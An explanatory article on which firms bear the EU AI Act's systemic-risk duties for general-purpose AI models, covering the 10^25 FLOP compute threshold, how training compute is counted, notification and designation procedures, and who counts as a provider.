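# Which firms bear the EU AI Act's systemic-risk obligations under the compute threshold

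## The two levels of duty for general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Its fifth chapter deals with the models on which those products are built. Every firm that supplies a general-purpose AI model in Europe must document the model and give some account of its training data. A firm whose model the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" must also look for dangers in the model, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Firms usually come under these heavier duties because of the size of their training runs. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic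 operations.

Suppose that a French, an American and a Chinese firm each release a large language model in Europe in the same week. The French firm used 4 × 10^24 operations to train its model and sells access to it. The American firm used 2 × 10^26 and also sells access. The Chinese firm used 3 × 10^25 and lets anyone download its model without charge under a free and open-source licence. Which duties does the AI Act place on each firm?

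The location of the three firms' headquarters makes very little difference to their duties. The Act applies to anyone, inside or outside the EU, who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The same text defines a "provider" as the firm or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. Giving its model away therefore does not exempt the Chinese firm. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts paid access over the internet, downloads, cloud services and integration into an app as placing a model on the market. The only duty that depends on where a firm is based is that a provider from outside the EU must, before placing a model on the market, appoint an authorised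 representative, a person or company in the Union with a written mandate to act on its behalf.

### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

The law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products (Future of Life Institute, *Article 51*). The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release.

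Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines use an indicative test of whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a large dataset. The Commission acknowledges that the test can be wrong in both directions. A very large model that could only transcribe speech might fall outside the definition, while a smaller model might be general enough to meet it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and a provider that prefers another reading should expect to have to defend it.

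Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a model means adjusting its parameters repeatedly, which takes an enormous number of these steps, and training compute is the cumulative total. The total includes pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from data in bulk. It also includes synthetic data generation and later training on narrower material, called fine-tuning, because developers use both to make the model more capable before they release it.

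The French firm used the least training compute of the three, but its 4 × 10^24 FLOP is still forty times the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose AI model. All three firms therefore have general-purpose AI models and must meet the first set of duties. Only the other two firms' models exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

### Why lawmakers used compute

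Systemic risk, as defined in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

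A key term is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the field advances. To apply it directly, a regulator would need to know what a new model can do, ideally before anyone uses it, but at that stage nobody knows this very well. According to the explanatory paragraph on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, or once firms start to work with it.

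Compute is easier to measure than capability. The developer has to pay for it and can usually tell in advance how much a training run will take, so the law can attach a duty to a model that does not exist yet. Compute also correlates with capability, at least loosely. The recital calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Lawmakers described 10^25 as an initial threshold and expected the Commission to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improved and to supplement it with benchmarks.

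The European Commission's *Article 51* page classifies a general-purpose AI model as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

Compute measures what goes into a model, and two developers can get quite different abilities out of the same amount. An efficient developer may reach the front of the field with less than 10^25 FLOP, which is one reason the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The opposite error seems likelier to grow, because as the industry uses more compute, a model can exceed 10^25 FLOP and still be far from the front. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models made this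 complaint in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the threshold may have been right when it covered a handful of models, but pointed to estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

### What each provider owes

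Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, there are four main ones:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider writes up the model's architecture, training, testing, data, compute and energy use, and keeps the file current. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can ask for it at any time.
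- **Information for downstream firms.** Companies that want to build the model into their own products must get enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider has to offer this without waiting for a request.
- **A copyright policy.** The provider needs a way of complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must detect and respect the notices by which rightsholders keep their works out of data mining.
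- **A summary of the training content.** The provider publishes this, in sufficient detail, on a template from the AI Office.

The four duties are mostly paperwork, though keeping it accurate over the life of a model takes some effort. None of them requires a provider to withhold a dangerous model. Releasing a model as free and open-source can exempt its provider from the two documentation duties, unless it is a systemic-risk model.

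For a systemic-risk model, the obligations start before release. Once a model meets the compute threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at the latest. It can use the same notice to argue that the model does not deserve the label. Article 55 then adds four duties on top of those in Article 53, which the European Commission summarises as follows:

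- **Model evaluation.** The provider tests the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the provider has to keep a record of it.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider looks for systemic risks at the level of the Union, traces their sources in the development, release or use of the model, and reduces them.
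- **Incident reporting.** The provider tracks serious incidents and possible remedies, and reports them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider protects both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, so that nobody can steal or misuse it.

The French firm has only the Article 53 duties, unless the Commission designates its model. The American firm has both sets of duties, and must also notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the Union. The Chinese firm has the same obligations as the American one, despite its free licence. Had it trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, a suitable licence could have exempted it from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. If the French and American firms swapped training runs, they would also swap obligations, except that the American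 firm would still be the one that needs a representative.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. If a model was on the European market before then, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so two similar models from the same firm may have different deadlines.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much work "assess and mitigate" requires, which could range from a memo to a month of laboratory work. The 2025 Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose AI models, while its Safety and Security Chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that does not adopt the Code must still meet all its obligations under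 the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Under the chapter that the Future of Life Institute hosts, a signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it will look for systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept, and who in the company is responsible. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release, it also carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable with a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it promises to go ahead only once the risks are acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable and under what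 conditions those reasons would no longer hold.

This is much more demanding than the text of Article 55, but it leaves the main judgement to the signatory, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office. Small and medium-sized firms may put less detail into the Model Report. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for public download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

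### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

In the first year that the duties applied, the AI Office could talk to providers and receive their notifications, but the Commission could not fine them. The Commission also promised that the AI Office would assume good faith if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately. That first year ended on 2 August 2026.

The Commission can now demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces these powers to Articles 91, 92 and 93, and the power to fine to Article 101. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual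 turnover or EUR 15 million, and adds that refusing a request for information is enough to be fined. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. At a turnover of EUR 100 billion, 3% is EUR 3 billion.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission will try technical dialogue with providers first and use its formal powers only when dialogue is insufficient. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. By mid-October, however, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was reporting that events at AI laboratories were testing the rules.

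### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act neither suspend nor defer the obligations on general-purpose AI models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products in sensitive uses, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are in a different chapter of the Act from the obligations on general-purpose models.

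Within the chapter on general-purpose AI models, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure, but must assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its conclusion. The lawmakers reason that codes have limited legal effect anyway and create no presumption that a provider complies. The regulation leaves the 10^25 threshold, both lists of duties and the fines for model providers unchanged.

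The Omnibus gives the AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine where the same corporate group makes both an AI system and the model inside it. Those powers concern the system. If the American firm runs a chatbot on its own model, it will in most cases answer to the AI Office for the chatbot as well, but its duties for the model stay the same.

### The argument about European champions

Critics say that rules for the most advanced models hold back the few European firms that might compete with American and Chinese ones. They argue that this damages Europe's digital sovereignty, its ability to build, choose and govern its own digital technology without depending on foreign firms or states. Defenders answer that the rules fall mainly on foreign firms and so cannot conflict with that aim. The Future of Life Institute page offers some support for the defenders. The experts behind the safety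 chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and the three models they named as examples came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But three examples from 2025 are weak evidence, and even if every covered provider were foreign, the burden could still reach Europeans who depend on their models.

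## How to count training compute against the threshold

The French firm in the example above had to decide which of its computations to count before it could estimate its total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. These details can determine whether a firm near the 10^25 threshold owes the heavier duties, but they hardly matter for the American firm, which is at twenty times the threshold.

The European Commission sets out the counting rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), mostly in an annex. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, examines the technical problems behind those rules. The Joint Research Centre reports that its experts' work informed the guidelines, but the Commission did not follow all of their advice.

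### When to estimate, and how precisely

A provider has to estimate its training compute before it starts the large pre-training run. Erben and colleagues expect a firm to be highly confident of the figure between a few days and two weeks before training, when it has fixed its configuration and committed its resources. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts, possibly before training begins. In the notice, the provider must give the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it reached that figure.

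A provider with a lower estimate has to keep monitoring its compute, and release does not end this. The European Commission treats everything that a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's life. If the French firm releases its model at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then spends 2.5 × 10^24 on further training in each of the next three quarters, the total reaches 1.15 × 10^25 and the firm has to notify. (Separate rules apply when another firm does the further training.)

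Providers may use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore acceptable even if the true figure turns out to be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the legal presumption depends on the compute the firm actually used, so a firm this close to the threshold takes a risk if it relies on the margin.

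### Which computation counts

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This is broader than the count for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which includes only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The same model can therefore have two different totals. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission gives these examples, and warns that the list of exclusions may change:

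| Computation | Included in the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the firm discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the firm merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
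| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what the staff learn | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

A firm may run hundreds of experiments before it settles on a design, but the compute they use counts only if it contributes to the final model. The total counted against the threshold can therefore be much smaller than the total compute the firm used.

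### Estimating from the model's architecture

A language model learns from text that the developer has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, each batch of tokens goes through the network twice. In the forward pass, the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the network to find out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Together that makes six, so:

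training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation is

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is almost four times the threshold. The research group Epoch AI lists the same figure.

The formula ignores some operations, mainly in the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the same text, and these grow with the length of the text. Meta trained Llama mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues calculated its training compute in more detail and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% more than the formula gives. The formula would be less reliable for a model trained mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or longer.

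Turning the formula round gives the number of tokens at which a model reaches the threshold. For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the figures are:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 70 billion | 23.8 trillion |
| 130 billion | 12.8 trillion |
| 400 billion | 4.2 trillion |

All of these quantities of text are attainable. Two of the small models that the European Commission uses to illustrate its formulas were trained on 36 trillion tokens each. Any dense model with more than about 46 billion parameters would exceed the threshold if trained on that many tokens. A firm that trains a medium-sized model for long enough can therefore be covered.

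Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts take up memory but perform no calculations on that token. Because the threshold is a number of operations performed, only the active parameters go into the formula. A mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, would need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens. A dense model of the same total size would need ten times as much, which is well over the threshold.

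The Commission's version of the formula multiplies by total parameters, but the annex gives it only for dense models, where all parameters are active. For other designs, the provider multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues state the rule about active parameters explicitly.

### Estimating from the hardware

A firm can also start from the chips it used:

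training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second the chip could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, it would pass the threshold in less than 18 days and reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 67 days. At 20% utilisation, both periods would double. A firm that estimates its compute before training has to guess its utilisation, though trial runs help.

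A chip's peak speed also depends on numerical precision, usually doubling when the number of bits is halved. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so a firm that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach the threshold in about half the time on the same machines.

The two methods often give different estimates. For 23 models with enough published detail, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and by considerably more for some models. They recommended that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product. The Commission instead lets the provider choose. A firm near the threshold could therefore report the lower figure, as long as it honestly believes that figure is within the 30% margin.

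Both methods are useful. The hardware method includes everything that ran on the chips, so it is hard to leave out a training stage by accident, and it reveals little about the model's design. But it cannot easily exclude work that doesn't count toward the threshold, especially when several jobs share a chip. The architecture method can assign operations to each stage, as the Commission's exclusions require, but the firm must remember to include every stage.

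### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

The AI Office can demand a provider's training records, but researchers and journalists have to work from what developers publish, which is often very little. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models confirmed to be above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be, but for which there were too few details to confirm it.

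When a developer has disclosed a model's parameters and training tokens, or the chips and training time, Epoch AI estimates compute with the same formulas a provider would use. Sometimes it can make a rough estimate from the training cost instead. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range entirely above the threshold.

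For language models without such clues, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that corresponds to the new model's score, and takes the median of these estimates. Because developers get better results from the same compute over time, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

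To test this method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too low but still correctly above the threshold. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese firm Alibaba, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which wrongly placed the model above the threshold, since the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

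Suppose the method gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a new model. With an average error, the true figure could be anywhere from 9.1 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. With an error at the top of the 90% interval, the range is 4 × 10^24 to 10^26. The estimate is a reason to think the model is probably covered and for the AI Office to ask, but it isn't precise enough to establish that the model is over the threshold. An estimate has to be above 5 × 10^25 to stay over the threshold even with a fivefold error.

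The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of models newer than those used to fit the curves, because newer models are likely to be more efficient. Epoch AI declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores for this reason. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because that extra computation may change the relationship between training compute and scores. In those cases it relied instead on the developer's known hardware and the likely size of the underlying model, and it labelled the results speculative.

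### Where the count and the capabilities come apart

Even a provider with perfect records has trouble counting its training compute, because the simple formula describes one long run over a fixed body of text. Developers now do much more than that, and some of it doesn't fit the counting rules well.

#### Synthetic data

Suppose the French firm used its 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 9.5 trillion tokens. To improve it, the firm has a 400-billion-parameter model write 8 trillion tokens of training text and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two FLOP per parameter, but the discarded tokens count too, so generation adds 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the tokens it keeps adds about 3 × 10^23. The total is now 1.07 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, mainly because of the compute used to generate the text. If the same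 text had been publicly accessible, the total would have been about 4.3 × 10^24.

Erben and colleagues advised against counting the compute used to generate reusable data. They argued that such data can train many different models and that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. But they acknowledged that the Act's recitals name synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute, and the Commission included it except where the data is public. In practice, a firm that buys synthetic text through another company's paid service may not know how large that company's model is, and so how much compute to count. UltraFeedback, a well-known training dataset, drew on 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute.

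#### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and can acquire abilities that would otherwise require much more training. The Commission lets the student's provider leave out the compute used to train the larger model. It does not mention the larger model's forward passes in distillation, but they seem to count under the general rule, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting them.

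The teacher model's forward passes can use more compute than the student's own training. If an 8-billion-parameter student learns from Llama 3.1 405B on 10 trillion tokens, its own training takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and Llama's forward passes take about 8.1 × 10^24. The sum is still below the threshold because it excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama.

Some lawyers read the guidelines differently. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, includes the original model's compute in that of a distilled variant. This reading has some support in the guidelines' broad concept of a model, which covers later development by the same provider. But the annex is more specific and excludes the original model's training compute even where the original and the distilled variant are the same model, so it seems the better guide for calculating compute. It is less clear whether a firm that distils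 its own systemic-risk model has made a new model, and such a firm would do well to ask the AI Office.

#### Merged models

A developer can combine the parameters of several finished models into one. If three separately trained models took 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, none reaches the threshold, but the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds it. The merged model may be only slightly more capable than the originals, so the count probably overstates what it can do, whereas the count tends to understate what a distilled model can do.

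Erben and colleagues would count the compute of a shared ancestor only once when a developer merges models descended from it. They proposed a more lenient rule for a developer that builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models, which is to count only the largest of them. They accept that a firm might hide some compute this way. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, their rule gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule gives 10^26, because it includes the compute behind all the weights that go into the new model. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute when a system only passes each question to the most suitable of several models, because this changes no parameters.

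#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Every attempt takes compute, even if the developer never uses it to update the model. A provider that applies the factor of six only to the tokens used for updates will leave out the compute used to generate the other attempts.

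The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves had little training value for any other model. Under the Commission's general rule, the compute used to generate a language model's practice attempts also counts. The compute used to train the model that scores those attempts does not count.

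Later training stages hardly mattered to the count for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues guessed that one of them, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, took about 1% of the compute of pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, they cite an estimate that training after the pre-training phase took about 20% of the total, a shift they say they would not have expected a year earlier. At that share, a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training totals 1.06 × 10^25, so a provider that counted only pre-training would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. The hardware method avoids this mistake if the provider includes the chips and hours used in the later stages.

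#### Compute spent when the model is used

A model can also give better answers if it computes for longer after a user asks a question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and selecting the best. This extra computation does not count toward the training total. A developer can therefore train a smaller model with less than 10^25 FLOP and make up part of the difference in answer quality by using more computation each time someone uses the model.

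Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out of a threshold aimed at developers, arguing that downstream users adopt these techniques. That argument fits a customer who asks a model the same question a hundred times and keeps the best answer, but it is less convincing for models like o1, whose developer built the long reasoning into the product. The compute used to train a model to reason this way does count, as does the compute for any searches run during training.

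## From crossing the threshold to being legally covered

Once a model passes the compute threshold, its provider must meet the systemic-risk obligations, even if the Commission has not yet made a decision. Article 52 of the Act sets out what the provider and the Commission do next.

### Notification

The two-week notification period can start before training does, because the European Commission expects providers to notify it as soon as they can reasonably foresee that a model is likely to meet the threshold.

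The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the notification duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A laboratory that trains a large model but doesn't plan to offer it in the EU therefore seems to have no duty to notify, though the duty would presumably arise if its plans changed.

If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The heavier duties apply from the day the model met the threshold, so the firm will have been in breach since that day. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* extends the same power to models whose status the Commission was unaware of.

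### Arguing that the model is an exception

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider's notice may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk.

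Lack of capability is the more promising argument, because by definition only a model with high-impact capabilities can pose systemic risk, and the standard for such capabilities rises as the leading models improve. Suppose that when the Chinese firm releases its model, the leading models have been trained with fifty times as much compute and score far higher on the usual benchmarks. The firm could submit its model's scores or, if it has not finished training, a forecast extrapolated from smaller runs. The European Commission strongly advises providers to add anything else that affects capability, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques, how the data was prepared and the tools the model will use.

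The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. If their benchmark scores were identical, the American firm, at twenty times the threshold, would have a harder case to make than the Chinese firm, at three times. Both firms' arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. Evidence that a model might be somewhat behind the leaders would probably not meet it.

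A firm cannot escape the systemic-risk obligations by showing that it has the risks under control. Suppose the American firm trains its model to refuse questions about making pathogens and adds a filter that blocks any answers that slip through. The European Commission would say that the model still presents a systemic risk, though an acceptable one. The firm would therefore still have a duty to reduce risks under Article 55, which it could use the filter to meet.

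Disregarding safeguards when classifying a model makes sense because they can fail. Users find ways around refusals, and anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filter. If safeguards could remove the classification, a provider would no longer be legally required to maintain them once it had shown that they worked. To avoid the classification, a provider has to show that the model would present no systemic risk even without any safety measures. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show this for a model that matches the best in the world.

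### The Commission's decision

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the European Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its views and let it see the file. The Commission must give reasons for its decision either way. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of this, and the provider's obligations continue in the meantime.

Suppose the Chinese firm notifies in March, its training run passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 May, and the Commission decides on 1 July. If the Commission rejects the firm's arguments, the firm has owed the heavier duties since 1 May. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the firm hears of the decision, after applying for two months. A provider must therefore be ready to comply when it crosses the threshold, even if it expects the Commission to accept its arguments.

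After acceptance, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example because further training has made the model much more capable, or if the provider learns that it gave seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

The European Commission says that it may consider evidence that becomes available after a provider gives notice, and that a decision rejecting the provider may set out conditions for a later reassessment. This helps firms that had only forecasts when they notified.

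### Designation below the threshold

When the Commission considers whether to designate a model below the threshold, it has to apply Annex XIII of the Act. The annex, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, contains seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens
- the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of training
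- the model's types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU's internal market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access
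- the number of registered end-users

Under recital 111, the Commission has to weigh these criteria together. Passing 10,000 business users therefore creates a presumption about a model's reach, but does not by itself make it a systemic-risk model. Still, two of the seven criteria concern how many people use a model rather than what it can do. If the French firm sold its 4 × 10^24 FLOP model to 12,000 European companies, the Commission would have a reason to examine it that would not apply to an equally capable model with fifty customers. The Commission also says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence.

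The provider of a highly capable model below the compute threshold can treat it as an ordinary general-purpose AI model until the Commission designates it. The Commission's practice supports this more clearly than the law does. Article 51 classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as a systemic-risk model, whatever its compute, and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission when a model meets that condition. Read strictly, these articles would oblige a firm to notify if its 8 × 10^24 FLOP model matched the best models in the world. But the Commission does not expect firms below the threshold to notify or to meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. The Court of Justice could read the articles differently. For now, a developer that trains efficiently or distils a small model from a large one can come close to the capabilities of the best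 models and take on the systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates its model.

Designation on the Annex XIII criteria takes effect when the provider hears of it and is not backdated. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

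### Who counts as the provider

All these duties fall on the provider, but it is not always obvious which firm that is when several are involved in a model. If a bank pays a laboratory to develop a model and then releases it under the bank's name, the European Commission regards the bank as the provider. If a developer uploads its model to another company's online repository, the developer is still the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium itself. A company that only buys its employees licences for a model already on the European market is not a provider.

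A firm places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Copying a model onto a customer's own servers counts. Using a model only for internal processes also counts if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the Union. A lender that gives no outsiders access to its model could therefore be a provider if it uses the model to decide on loan applications from people in the Union. The Act does not cover models that a firm develops and uses solely for scientific research.

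#### Models supplied outside the EU

A foreign developer that sells access to European customers is a provider, and must appoint its authorised representative in the Union before it starts selling. It can also become a provider without dealing with Europe. Suppose the American firm supplies its 2 × 10^26 FLOP model to a German software company's office in Chicago, and the German company builds it into an accounting program that it sells in Europe. In the European Commission's view, the model enters the Union market with the program. The American firm is then the provider of the model, and the German company has only whatever duties the Act attaches to the program as an AI system.

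The American firm can avoid this by excluding the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover both distribution and use of the model there, including its integration into products for Europe. If the German company integrates the model into such a product anyway, it becomes the model's provider and must meet the heavier duties itself.

The German company probably could not meet most of these obligations without the developer's help, since it did not train the model and may be able to access it only over the internet. But the developer is no longer a provider under the Act, so it has no duty under Article 53 to supply documentation. Unless the company can secure that help by contract, it would be wise to choose another model.

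### Firms that modify another firm's model

European companies more often adapt existing models than train large ones from scratch. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for an adapted model. The European Commission has tried to settle this in its guidelines, under which a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

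If the modifier does not know the original figure, it should try to estimate it. If it cannot reasonably do that either, it uses one-third of a legal threshold instead: one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose AI model. For the three firms' models, the limits are:

| Original model | Training compute | Limit for the modifier | Limit if the original figure is unknown |
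|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Chinese | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| American | 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

A European firm would become a provider of the modified Chinese model only if the modification alone used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold that applies to a new systemic-risk model. Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips, described above, would take almost 18 days to do that much computation.

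Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less compute. Suppose the Chinese model is dense and has 200 billion parameters, which implies that it was trained on 25 trillion tokens. A European company that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of legal documents uses 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than one eight-thousandth of the limit. To exceed the limit, the company would have to train it on more than 8.3 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test at present. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, since firms may come to use much more compute on modifications.

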